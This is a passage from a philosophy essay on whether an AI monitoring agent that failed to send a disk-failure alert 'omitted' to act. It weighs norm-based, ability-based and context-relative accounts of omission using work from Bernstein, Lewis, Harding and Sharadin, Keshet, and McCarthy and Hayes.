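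On Paprzycka's explanation, the chairman had a duty not to harm the environment, was able to keep it, and knowingly did not. People who call the harm intentional mean that he intentionally omitted to keep this duty. He broke no duty by helping, so in that case they look for an intention and find none. This fits the reasons participants give, which concern what he knew in the harm case and what he wanted in the help case. But the experiment shows at most that norms affect how people describe conduct. It is not evidence that a norm is enough without ability, because the chairman could easily have rejected the programme.

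### Omissions of impossible acts

Bernstein (2016), in *Omission Impossible*, argues that a mathematician can omit to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, even though nobody could prove it. On her account, an omission consists of an event that happened, such as singing karaoke, an event that did not happen, such as watering a plant, and a relation of similarity between them that depends on context. The second event belongs to another possible world (a complete way things could have been) or, in an impossible omission, to an impossible world. Suppose the mathematician tries to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Her proof is similar enough to the impossible one for the two to stand in this relation.

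Bernstein therefore drops ability altogether. She distinguishes omissions from mere absences by how far the missing event lies from the actual world. A world in which the person next door waters the plant is closer than one in which Abraham Lincoln does. Similarly, the mathematician is closer than an untrained student to proving that 2 + 2 = 5, though the proof is impossible, so only the mathematician's failure to prove it counts as an omission.

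Bernstein denies that norms make an omitted action a closer possibility. On her account, a promise to water the plant doesn't bring the watering closer, and anyone near the plant could have watered it and so caused its death by omission. Her paper therefore removes the ability condition without supporting the claim that an unmet expectation is enough. Suppose that a second agent on the same server has a working messaging tool but no instructions about disks. On Bernstein's account, it probably omitted to alert the engineer, since only a small change would have led it to send a message, but on the norm-based view it omitted nothing.

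A common objection is that any conditional about an impossible event is trivially true, so talk of impossible omissions has no content. Bernstein answers with pairs of examples. If the mathematician had squared the circle, geometry textbooks would have changed, but it seems false that the school bus would have stopped being yellow. She also imagines a bet in which she wins $1,000 if she states a true contradiction and pays $1,000 if she fails. She fails, and it seems true and informative that she would have kept her money if she had succeeded.

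These examples are fairly convincing as examples of failing. But Kleinig's man who misses an appointment because of an accident also fails to keep it, and on Kleinig's account he does not omit to keep it. So someone can accept everything Bernstein says about the bet and still hold that a person omits only what she could have done.

### Recording missing acts by duty

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, build norm-based omissions into software. Their system keeps a signed record of the messages between robots, language models and human supervisors, and uses it to work out who was responsible when something goes wrong. The record has no entry for a message that nobody sent, so the system adds a variable for each act that someone had a duty to perform but didn't, such as a supervisor's order to halt a machine. It adds no variable for an absent act that nobody had a duty to perform.

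Audita reports separately on duty, breach, causation and harm. To test causation, it reruns the incident with the missing act included and checks whether the risk of harm falls. Each cause then receives a grade:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a minimal set of messages or absences whose reversal would have averted the harm, and W is a set of other factors that the test holds fixed at their actual values. |X| and |W| are their sizes. If a halt order would have prevented the accident by itself, its absence has a grade of 1. If either of two commands was enough to cause the accident, averting it requires reversing both, so each has a grade of ½.

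Neither the causal test nor the breach test establishes that the silent party could have acted. The causal test reruns an accident with a halt order added, which shows what the order would have achieved but not whether the supervisor had a working radio. For the breach test, a duty in the form that Du and Chen require for their guarantees is a computable rule whose only inputs are a party's own messages, including its registered absences, and the messages it received. A broken radio can therefore prevent a finding of breach only if it leaves some trace in those messages and the duty includes an exception for it. An operator could add an ability condition this way, but it would be part of a particular duty rather than part of what an omission is.

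Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated robot accidents. In 300 cases built around an omission, it assigned responsibility with an error of 0. Without its duty component, its error was 0.5, the same as for language models used as judges. In another 74 accidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered a halt. Audita assigned blame only to the party that should have given the order. The language-model judges assigned blame to an innocent party in 67 to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the party at fault. People who search a log for a culprit may make the same mistake, because the log contains only what the parties did.

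The perfect scores are less impressive because Du and Chen also built the benchmark, and its correct answers appear to depend on duties as well. A more informative result is that when they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always come with the standard used to reach it. On the norm-based view, omissions are also relative to a standard, so the monitoring agent omitted to send the message relative to the operators' instruction.

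### Whether people think that "ought" implies "can"

Most philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that a person is obliged to do something only if she is able to do it. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments to test whether ordinary moral judgements follow this principle. Participants repeatedly attributed obligations to people who were unable to fulfil them, regardless of the type, duration or scope of the inability and how serious the consequences of inaction were.

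In the eighth experiment, however, Buckwalter and Turri found that judgements of blame were highly sensitive to ability. They suggest that common sense might accept "blame implies can" instead.

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) dispute the finding about obligation. In *Does ought imply can?*, they argue that the experiments had design problems. They think the principle that ought implies can arguably reflects something basic about the ordinary concept of obligation.

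Participants may also doubt the inability that a story describes. In *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability*, a University of Waterloo press release about the research, Turri reports that people are less willing to believe that someone cannot drive because of clinical depression than because of a physical injury. They are also more willing to blame a person with a psychological inability, perhaps because they assume that one can get over it. Similarly, participants in a study about AI would probably accept that an agent without a messaging tool cannot send messages, but they might think that a model described as unable to read a log correctly under a certain prompt could have tried harder. A good study would therefore ask what participants believe the system can do before asking whether they blame it.

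Even if the experiments are sound, they concern obligation and blame rather than omission. Their results favour the norm-based view if people use "omit" wherever they see an unfulfilled obligation, but favour the ability requirement if people use it only where they would also consider blame. One could test this by describing nights (a) and (f) to different groups and asking each whether the agent should have sent the message, whether it failed to and whether it omitted to.

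The answers would show how people use these words, which matters to anyone who defends a definition by appealing to ordinary speech, as many of the philosophers in this debate do. They would not settle which distinction an accident investigator ought to draw, and people could use "omit" in ways that do not fit any single definition.

### The agent with no messaging tool

On night (a), the agent had no messaging tool connected. If an unmet expectation is enough, the agent still omitted to send the message, which is hard to believe. One sentence in the prompt would have created the omission. The operators could create more omissions, without changing the agent's competence or tools, by instructing it to physically replace the disk or to predict every failure a year ahead. Similarly, once the officer ordered von Wright's soldier to swim across a river he cannot swim across, the soldier would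 have omitted to do so by staying on the bank.

A defender of the view can reply that the norm lapses when the act is impossible. The agent had no duty to send a message on night (a), so it did not omit to send one. But this reply brings the ability condition back. Write O for "the agent omitted the act", N for "a norm required the act of the agent", C for "the agent could do it" and D for "the agent did it". Then:

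- O ↔ N ∧ ¬D (an omission is an unmet requirement)
- N → C (the norm lapses if the agent cannot do the act)
- therefore O → C (an omission requires that the agent could do the act)

This reply brings back the requirement that the view was supposed to replace. It also needs Austin's all-in sense of "could", which covers opportunity as well as ability, because on night (a) the agent may have lacked only the tool. The defender therefore ends up requiring ability, opportunity and a norm, which is stricter than von Wright's condition.

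The reply also implies that an agent would escape the duty by disabling its own messaging key. The defender can answer that the agent broke an earlier duty to keep the key working, but this is no more satisfying than the similar answer about Planted Sharks. Anyone who adopts the norm-based view because it matches ordinary speech also has to explain why Buckwalter and Turri's participants did not treat inability as cancelling the duty.

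Paprzycka's definition avoids these problems by keeping ability separate from duty. If "ought" implied "can" in the relevant sense, her second condition would be redundant, because the first would already guarantee it. On accounts like hers, an agent can still have a duty it is unable to fulfill, but the inability rules out an intentional omission. Canavotto's logic for assessing culpable failures to act also treats possibility separately. It distinguishes the actions that no objective impediment prevents from the narrower set that also fits the agent's setting or intentions.

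The defender can instead grant that the norm survives and distinguish a shortfall from an omission. An alarm clock with a broken bell falls short of what it is supposed to do, but few people would say that it omitted to ring. Likewise, the monitoring service fell short of its contract on all six nights. The customer can ask for a refund for each night, just as Bernstein owes $1,000 even though nobody could have won her bet. One can still check a system against its specification without first settling what it was able to do, which is the most useful part of the norm-based approach. But the defender has given up the claim that an unmet expectation is enough for an omission. Something else has to distinguish omissions from other shortfalls, and ability and opportunity are the obvious candidates.

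Finally, the defender could accept that the agent omitted to send the message, but try to make this less strange by pointing out that the expectation comes from a contract about the whole monitoring service, including the staff who connect its tools. "The service omitted to alert the engineer" sounds much more natural than "the model omitted to alert the engineer". But this is probably because the service could have sent an alert, since someone on the staff could have connected the tool that afternoon.

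## The view that "could have" depends on what is held fixed

On night (a), the monitoring agent had no messaging tool, so it could not have messaged the engineer. If staff had connected a tool that afternoon, the agent could have. Both statements are true, because the first takes the missing tool as given and the second does not. On the third view of omissions, every claim about what an agent could have done works this way. "The agent could have sent the message" is neither true nor false until the speaker or the context determines which facts to hold fixed. If an omission requires that the agent could have acted, the same goes for "the agent omitted to send the message".

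### Lewis and Kratzer on "can"

David Lewis made the point in 1976 with an example about speaking Finnish. An ape cannot speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system do not allow it. Lewis's did, so he could speak Finnish relative to those facts, but not relative to the fact that he had never learnt the language. A biologist comparing humans with apes and an employer looking for an interpreter would give opposite answers about Lewis without disagreeing. Garrett (2026) states the account in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*: relative to certain facts, a person can do something if and only if those facts are compatible with his doing it.

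Taken literally, this view makes it too easy to count as having an ability. Garrett points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Donald Trump being president, but it would be absurd to conclude that Lewis could speak Finnish relative to that fact. Speaking Finnish is even logically compatible with never having learnt it. One natural repair is to require that the facts held fixed bear on the act and include how the relevant things work, such as how people learn languages or how a trained network turns one text into another.

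Holding fixed what happened later can also lead to mistakes. Suppose a garden gate stood open all day and a man walked past it. In Garrett's view he could have closed it, even though he could not have closed it consistently with the fact that it stayed open. Anyone who holds that fact fixed confuses "did not" with "could not". The same mistake is easy to make with the record of an AI agent's run. The complete record shows that no message was sent, and relative to the complete record, no agent could have done anything it did not do.

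In 1977 the linguist Angelika Kratzer gave words like "can" a general meaning along similar lines, which Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, sets out briefly. The context supplies a set of facts. Let F be the set of possible worlds in which all of those facts hold. Then:

"S can do A" is true ↔ S does A in at least one world in F

Each further fact held fixed can remove worlds from F but never adds any. Holding more facts fixed can therefore make a true "can" claim false, but not the reverse. When one person says the agent could have sent the message and another says it could not, the first may simply be holding fewer facts fixed.

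Requiring only one such world is a weak condition, though. In Santorio's example, a child who is bad at darts says she can hit the bull's-eye on her next throw. This seems untrue, although there is a world in which she hits it by luck. The problem is worse for language models, because random sampling usually leaves at least a tiny probability for almost any text. On this definition, a model could do almost anything that can be done by writing. Santorio excludes lucky successes by also requiring that some state of the subject be causally sufficient for the act, given the background circumstances. An expert's intention to throw is enough to hit the target if nobody pushes her and there is no sudden gust of wind, but a beginner also needs luck. The requirement does not involve agency, since we also say that steel is able to withstand a certain pressure. We can therefore apply it to software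 without deciding whether software acts.

Santorio writes the darts case as a set of equations, and version (d), the case of the misread log, fits the same form. Let each variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no. W is whether training has made the model competent to read logs, P is whether the prompt is one that works, K is whether the messaging key is valid, and S is whether the message goes out. Simplifying a good deal:

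S = min(W, P, K)

The message goes out only if W, K and P are all 1. On night (d), W and K are 1 but P is 0. If a working prompt counts as a favourable background circumstance, like calm air in darts, then W = 1 is sufficient for S = 1, and the agent could have sent the message. If the background includes the actual prompt, no state of the model is sufficient, and the agent could not have sent it. So applying the stricter definition still requires specifying the background.

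The view also leaves some cases without an answer. It sounds wrong to say that a person with one ticket in a fair lottery is able to win, and just as wrong to say that she is unable to. Version (e) may be another such case if only luck separates the three successful runs from the other seven.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) applies the philosophy of ability to language models. It leaves open whether models are agents and focuses mainly on general abilities rather than specific ones.

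Harding and Sharadin first have to decide what counts as the model. They count only the trained network, and treat the prompt and all of the scaffolding as background conditions, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. They compare these conditions to those for testing Kevin, an imaginary expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The light in the room and the time he gets with each vase affect his answers, but they are not part of Kevin. Harding and Sharadin regard their choice as largely a convention, and defend it by arguing that researchers vary prompts and settings while still claiming to test the same model.

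They add a rule for drawing the boundary elsewhere. To the extent that a feature of the scaffolding stays the same across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. If the operators rewrite the monitoring agent's prompt every week, the prompt is a background condition, and on night (d) a competent model was given a bad prompt. If the agent is a sealed product whose prompt nobody changes, the prompt is part of the product, so the company bought a product that misreads logs.

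This works well for comparing models but less well for finding out what happened on a particular night. A vendor could make a prompt count as part of the product by never testing another one. If an investigator tried a different wording a month later, the prompt would count as a background condition again, although nothing about that night would have changed.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) gives a different account of the boundary. On this account, performance depends on both the agent and its context, so the disposition to succeed belongs to the two together. One example, adapted from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to find his way around. If a prompt is like the notebook, version (d) involves two systems, only one of which can read the log. Deciding what to hold fixed then means deciding which system the operators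 were running.

Harding and Sharadin consider what they call the orthodox analysis, which they think most people in machine learning implicitly use. On this analysis, a model is able to do X if and only if it reliably does X under some background conditions. One merit of the analysis is that failing under one prompt does not prove an inability, just as Kevin does not lose his ability to spot forgeries when the light is poor.

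Its fault is that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Suppose that a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Similarly, an agent instructed to message the engineer every night, whatever the log contains, would send a message every night that a disk failed, but this would not show that it can detect disk failures. Harding and Sharadin also give a real example. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shallow rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

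They therefore add a condition about trying:

An AI system M is able to do X if and only if there are background conditions under which M reliably succeeds in doing X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the "if" part, and they do not claim that it is trying in the full human sense. As a test for it, they propose that an output is directed at doing X if and only if:

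1. the output changes when one changes the input in ways that matter to X;
2. the output stays the same when one changes the input in ways that do not matter to X.

If a model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 fails the first condition. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to produce 57. To test the monitoring agent, an investigator could delete the disk error from the log and check that the alert disappears, then change the date format and check that the alert remains. The agent that messages the engineer every night would fail the first check.

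On night (d), the model reported that the disks were healthy. If it would have reported this whatever the log contained, it was not trying to read the log, and an evaluator following Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard the run. If its reports vary with the log but are wrong about this error, it tried and failed. Either way, on their analysis, it is able to read the log, provided it reliably succeeds when it tries under the other prompt.

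They acknowledge that the test has limits. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, so nothing is left to use for the second condition. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same output, so it may be necessary to examine the model's internal workings. They also advise caution about a model that tries on only a very narrow range of inputs.

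Knowing that some other prompt would have worked is of little help to the engineer who slept through the failure. For questions like hers, Harding and Sharadin introduce deployment-specific abilities. To test for one, we hold fixed the conditions that are fixed in the deployment and use only inputs that the system could meet there. A deployment can mask an ability, as when a perfect content filter blocks every output of some kind, but it can also give a system an ability that it lacks in general. Suppose that Kevin has merely memorised which of certain vases are forgeries, and works for an auctioneer who shows him only those vases. He can detect forgeries in that job, though not in general. The monitoring agent on night (d), by contrast, may have the general ability to read the log but not the deployment-specific one. Because an omission happens in a particular deployment, the deployment-specific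 ability is more relevant than the general one.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same definition of a capability in terms of trying. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that a test score is evidence of a capability only given a theory of what that capability is. They also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. An evaluator who reports that a model "can read logs" has made some of the choices Lewis described about what to hold fixed.

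### Lehrer's objection

In 1968 Keith Lehrer published what became the best-known objection to conditional analyses of ability. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) discusses a version in which someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy and is unable to try to take a piece. The conditional is true, because he would succeed if he tried, but he is not able to take a piece.

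Kittle argues that a small addition cannot fix the problem. Most of these analyses treat trying to do something as acting, under a description that leaves open whether the person succeeds. Asking whether Larry can try is then asking whether he can act, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain. Roderick Chisholm proposed adding the condition that nothing already guarantees the person will not try. Kittle replies with the case of Kasumi, who has entered a prize draw without knowing it. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone her at 1:05 to say she has won a car. If she tried to claim the car at 1:06, she would get it, and nothing guarantees that she will not try. But before the call comes, claiming the car is not within her power. A tool call to which a model assigns a probability of 0.01% is possible in the same way, and few people would say on that basis that the model can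 make it.

Harding and Sharadin discuss the objection in connection with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. They think this training in practice leaves most abilities intact and only makes the model less likely to try certain things, because unusual prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. If the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt ever led the model to try, we would want to say that it had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

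Suppose a developer trains a monitoring model never to call the messaging tool, because an earlier version kept waking engineers over trivial warnings. One night a disk fails. The tool is available, its key is valid and the model reads the log correctly, but it only writes a report for the morning. When testers insert the first few tokens of a tool call into the model's output, it completes the call with the right address and a clear message, so it would succeed if it started a call.

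If the training is imperfect and some odd prompt still produces a call, the model has the general ability on Harding and Sharadin's analysis, but it is in Larry's position when the operators' prompt is held fixed. If the training is perfect, the model is in Larry's position under every prompt, and their analysis in its original form seems to imply that it can send the message. They are not sure of this, because their notion of trying is so thin that the conditional may have no definite truth value. If a repair is needed, they suggest borrowing one from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, which requires that some action be "practically available" to the model such that, if it tried to perform that action, it would do X. They propose measuring availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing the action. This probability is close to zero for the perfectly trained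 model under every prompt, so the model cannot send the message, which seems right.

Kittle rejects the repair in its original form, on which an action is available if the person could reasonably decide in favour of it. Larry might not know about his phobia, and might reasonably decide to have a piece of candy. Measuring availability by probability avoids this case, because what counts is how likely the attempt is, and good reasons for it make no difference. But Kittle also argues that once the extra condition correctly settles whether someone can try, the conditional has no work left to do. For language models, it does seem to have some. If a model can succeed only by trying, then:

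P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

A model that tries in three runs out of ten and always succeeds when it tries has the same success rate as a model that always tries and succeeds in three runs out of ten. Availability concerns how often the model tries, and the conditional concerns how often its attempts succeed. The difference matters for repairing the system. According to Harding and Sharadin, putting worked examples in the prompt can get a model to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

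*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws a related distinction between what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that predictions of performance improve when they take propensities into account. The distinction is clear for a model that usually avoids the messaging tool but much less clear for the perfectly trained model, because a tendency that no prompt can overcome is hard to distinguish from an inability.

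Clarke's requirement that a person have had the power to form an intention plays the same role as practical availability. The perfectly trained model does not meet it, because the training took effect long before the disk failed. The model's case resembles the variant of Sloth in which the monitor has already removed John's power to intend a rescue.

An account based on intending may also avoid the circularity Kittle describes, because it can treat the power to intend separately from the ability to act. Clarke does something similar for people who never think of acting, such as a man who does not think to help his neighbour move a broken washing machine. To have been able to help intentionally, the man must plausibly have been able to think of helping, but having a thought come to mind is not an action. As with the forgotten milk, the evidence for this capacity is what usually happens in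 similar situations. In version (d), a plan to send an alert does appear under other prompts, so whether the system meets Clarke's requirement depends on whether a night with another prompt counts as a similar situation, and therefore again on what we hold fixed.

### Three rules for what to hold fixed

The following rules are all plausible ways to decide whether an agent could have acted on a particular occasion. Each also holds fixed the trained network and the fact that a disk failed.

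- The *full-history rule*: hold fixed everything up to the moment of action, including what the model has already written.
- The *deployer's-settings rule*: hold fixed whatever the deployer set, such as the prompt, the tool list and the sampling settings, and let the other details vary as they would in that deployment.
- The *own-output rule*: hold fixed everything except what the system itself produced.

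Under the full-history rule, the agent in version (d) could not have sent the message. By the time a call was due, the model had written that the disks were healthy, and a call to report a failure hardly ever follows such a sentence. This test for ability is too demanding. Clarke holds that the man with the noisy neighbour could not help intentionally without thinking of it, but that he was still able to help while not thinking of it. The full-history rule considers only whether the agent could have sent an alert *after concluding that nothing was wrong*.

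Setting the moment of action earlier, before the model has written anything, makes no difference in version (d), where the prompt still produces the misreading, but it means that the agent in version (f) could have sent the message. However, software usually generates its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the history includes the seed, only one continuation is possible, and no agent could ever have done anything it did not do. Hard determinists accept this conclusion about people too, but as Clarke observes, few of us see things that way in daily life.

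The deployer's-settings rule concerns something close to Harding and Sharadin's deployment-specific ability. If the operators' prompt makes the model misread every disk failure, the agent could not have sent the alert. But if the model misreads only the error codes of one make of disk, most disk failures in this deployment would lead to an alert. Under this rule, the agent could then have sent one, even if repeating the night with the same log would never produce an alert.

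Under the own-output rule, the log and the prompt are held fixed, and only the system's output can vary. An investigator can test this by rerunning the night's events. In version (d), the model misreads the log again, so the agent could not have sent the message. The answer changes if the system wrote the prompt itself, as in some systems where a main model writes instructions for other models. Suppose the operators only told the system to watch the disks, and the main model wrote the prompt that caused the misreading. If the main model usually writes prompts that work, the system could have sent the message.

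The table shows whether the agent could have sent the message under each rule. For the full-history rule, the moment of action is when a call was due.

| Case | Full history | Deployer's settings | Own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d), operators' prompt causes misreading of every disk failure | no | no | no |
| (d), operators' prompt causes misreading of one make of disk | no | yes | no |
| (d), system wrote this prompt but usually writes good ones | no | yes | yes |
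| (f), message goes out in nearly every repetition | no | yes | yes |

If one holds only the trained network fixed, as for a general ability, the answer is yes in every row.

The own-output rule is probably the best of the three for omissions, because it does not excuse an agent because of its own mistakes but does take account of other people's. For example, if the agent itself had disabled a messaging key, the disabled key would not show that the agent could not have sent the message. Unlike Clarke's revised condition, the rule gives this result whether or not the agent was responsible for disabling the key. It also matters less whether the prompt is part of the system, since the rule depends on who wrote the prompt. One still has to say which system is the agent. If it is only the model that read the log, a prompt from the main model came from outside.

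All of these rules treat a prompt as either fixed or free, but a late proposal by Lewis, which Garrett reports from notes discovered after Lewis's death, allows for degrees. On this proposal, a person is able to do something if and only if there are no obstacles, and an obstacle is something that would prevent the act and "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". If changing one or two words of the prompt would lead to a correct reading, the prompt is not an obstacle, and the agent on night (d) was able to send the message. If only a complete rewrite would help, the prompt is an obstacle. It is hard to decide what counts as a little different, because a change that looks trivial to a person may have a large effect on a model.

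### Whether omission becomes a matter of choice

James Van Cleve objected that on Lewis's account, a man menaced by a crocodile can escape relative to some facts and cannot relative to others, and there is no further answer to whether he can escape. Garrett replies that Lewis would happily admit that there is no absolute "can". But the objection is more worrying for omissions, because the people who choose the facts may benefit from their choice. If the prompt causes the model to misread one make of disk, the operators can use the deployer's-settings rule to claim that the agent omitted to send the message, while the vendor can use the own-output rule to deny this.

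Part of the answer is that people choose what to hold fixed, but they don't choose the result once they have done so. Lewis could choose whether to talk about his larynx or his training, but neither choice enabled him to speak Finnish. Once the operators and the vendor state their rules for what to hold fixed, further runs can prove either of them wrong.

The purpose of asking also limits what can usefully be held fixed. Someone watching the crocodile wants to know whether running would work, so the fixed facts must include the crocodile but not the man's death. People usually ask about an omission to find out whether a failure came from the agent or from its circumstances. The full-history rule is badly suited to this because it counts the agent's own errors among the circumstances, and holding only the trained network fixed is no better because it ignores the circumstances.

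The relevant circumstances are also those of the occasion being discussed, not those in which the discussion takes place. Kittle imagines some friends at a heavy metal gig who wonder which of them will be able to memorise a pack of cards at a classical concert the next day. Mary can do it only while heavy metal is playing, so she will not be able to do it at the concert, although she could do it at the gig. Similarly, an investigator who finds a better prompt in the laboratory has learnt something about the model, but has not shown that the agent could have sent the message that night.

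These considerations do not always settle on a single rule. A customer deciding whether to renew the contract may care about how the agent handles disk failures in general, for which the deployer's-settings rule is better, while someone investigating what happened on one night may prefer the own-output rule. They can both be right about the same unsent message, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks there must be a single fact about whether the agent omitted to send it. But the parties can avoid choosing a rule after seeing which one favours them. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to register their test for trying in advance, and a company could similarly write the rule into its contract with the vendor before any disk fails.

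## The view that AI systems cannot omit and only people can

Some people deny that the monitoring agent omitted anything on any of the six nights. They say that software can malfunction or fall short of its specification, but that only people and organisations can omit to act.

### Sampling and choice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for anything:

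1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", in which actions express commitments that the agent can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. It is also the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither of the things that it requires.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

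Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about the dog, and the thought has that meaning for her. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people read it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet classes language models with thermometers, so the false report on night (d) that all is well would be a malfunction.

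Keshet argues that version (e), which succeeds in three of ten runs, is not a case of choice, because the runs differ only through random sampling and nothing in that process weighs a message against silence or commits to either. Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may generate several candidate answers. The system then picks an answer by its likelihood, its agreement with the other candidates or an external score, and Keshet denies that this amounts to recognising a reason as a reason.

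Keshet seems right that random variation is not choice, but the fourth premise is less secure. It rests partly on a description of training in which a model learns to predict human text and never samples its own outputs. This fits the first stage of training, but in reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, and training favours those that score well. That doesn't establish that the model takes its outputs as its own, but a description of the first stage alone cannot rule it out.

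The argument also concerns responsibility, and someone could accept all of it and still say that the agent omitted to send the message. To rule this out, a sceptic could add that an agent omits only what it has committed itself to doing. The man who forgets the milk had promised to bring it, so he fell short of his own commitment, whereas the instruction to message the engineer expressed the operators' commitment. Requiring a choice instead would not work, because the man never chose to leave the milk in the shop. Requiring a commitment is probably the best way to get from Keshet's argument to the view that AI systems cannot omit, but it conflicts with Zimmerman's example of a runner who omits to run on Sundays without having committed himself to anything.

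### Agency as something that people grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reach a similar view from sociology and anthropology. They divide agency into flexibility and accountability, and object to treating it as a property that a model has more or less of. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. Accountability covers whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and whether one has a right or a duty to behave that way. In their account, no machine can have accountability by itself, because accountability consists in how others treat the machine.

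In a comparison of six definitions of an agent that AI researchers published in the mid-1990s, all six include control over behaviour, but only one includes any element of accountability, which is an expectation that agents return favours.

Timaite and Castelle suggest testing whether a present-day system is an agent in their sense by asking its users whether they would blame it for a failure, whether they consider it answerable for what it did, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return. They think some of these questions still sound absurd. If they do, the monitoring agent cannot yet omit anything.

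They also warn that companies may benefit when the public regards AI systems as agents, because blame for a failure can then shift from the company to the software. They use the term "agency washing" for how companies could avoid liability if the law made AI systems persons. The monitoring agent's vendor might try something similar by telling the customer that the agent omitted to send the alert, hoping the customer will not investigate further.

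But Timaite and Castelle allow that AI systems could be agents. Law or custom could make a system accountable within a limited domain, and they point out that California has granted and revoked such a licence for autonomous vehicles. Their argument therefore supports the claim that AI systems do not omit now, not that they cannot.

A difficulty for this view is that if treating something as an agent is enough to make it one, then operators who sincerely blame the monitoring agent have made it an agent, and a company that persuades everyone to blame its software has deceived nobody. Timaite and Castelle come close to accepting the first result, since they say that language models are agents for researchers who treat them as agents. Anyone who wants to call an attribution mistaken needs another standard. Ability and opportunity are plausibly part of that standard, because it seems wrong to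 blame an agent for not sending a message when it has no messaging tool, whatever the local custom.

### The argument from determinism

Another argument for the sceptical view relies on the full-history rule with the random seed included. For a given trained network, the input x, the settings c and the seed r together determine the output y:

y = f(x, c, r)

The agent therefore could not have sent the message even on night (f). If an omission requires that the agent could have acted, no AI system has ever omitted anything.

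This argument would also rule out omissions by people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* introduces determinism as the claim that the laws of nature are deterministic rather than probabilistic and that they cover everything. If that is true, the operator who forgot to connect the messaging tool could not have connected it either. To exempt people, the sceptic has to claim that human actions are not determined, which is a claim about physics and has little to do with AI.

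Keshet holds that free will does not require indeterminism. Keshet's objection in the case of language models is that they do not respond to reasons or own what they produce, so a reply to the argument from determinism does not answer it.

### "Can" for a deterministic machine

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by comparing the actions open to it. Such a program has to infer that it has alternatives, consistently with being a deterministic machine, so they needed an exact sense of "can" that is compatible with determinism.

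They represent the world as a system of automata. Each automaton has an internal state and sends signals to others, and its state at one moment, together with the signals it receives, determines its state at the next. To find out whether automaton p can bring about some condition:

1. Disconnect the lines that carry p's output signals.
2. Replace them with external inputs, which one may set to anything.
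3. Ask whether some sequence of signals on these inputs would eventually put the system in a state that meets the condition.

If there is such a sequence, p can bring the condition about. What p would actually have sent makes no difference.

Their example has three automata, which all start in state 0. Write a₂ for the state of automaton 2, and s₁ and s₃ for the signals from automata 1 and 3. Then:

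a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)

Automaton 1 sends 2 at time 0 and 1 at every later time. Automaton 3 always sends 0. The table shows the state of automaton 2 in the actual system and after two replacements.

| Signals | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automaton 1 sends 1 at time 0 instead of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Automaton 3 sends 1 each time instead of 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

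Automaton 2 is never actually in state 1. Automaton 1 can put it there, because sending 1 at time 0 would do so. Automaton 3 cannot, because signals are never negative and so, whatever it sends, automaton 2 reaches at least state 2 at the first step and never goes down. In a later essay on free will, McCarthy (2000) says of the same example that automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 "but won't".

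We can apply the test to the monitoring agent by supposing that the model wrote different text. On nights (d), (e) and (f), a correct tool call would have reached the engineer, so the model could have sent the message. On night (a), nothing the model wrote would have sent it, unless another tool could have done so. The seed is irrelevant because the test ignores everything that determines what the model actually writes.

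Someone who thinks that determinism rules out free will can object that automaton 1 always sends 2 in state 0, so it is like Larry, who is unable to try to take the red candy. The definition does not answer this objection. McCarthy and Hayes claim only that a machine needs this notion of "can" when it decides what to do, since it has not yet computed what it will do, and that the notion often matches everyday speech. This is enough to show that "could have" has a clear use for deterministic machines.

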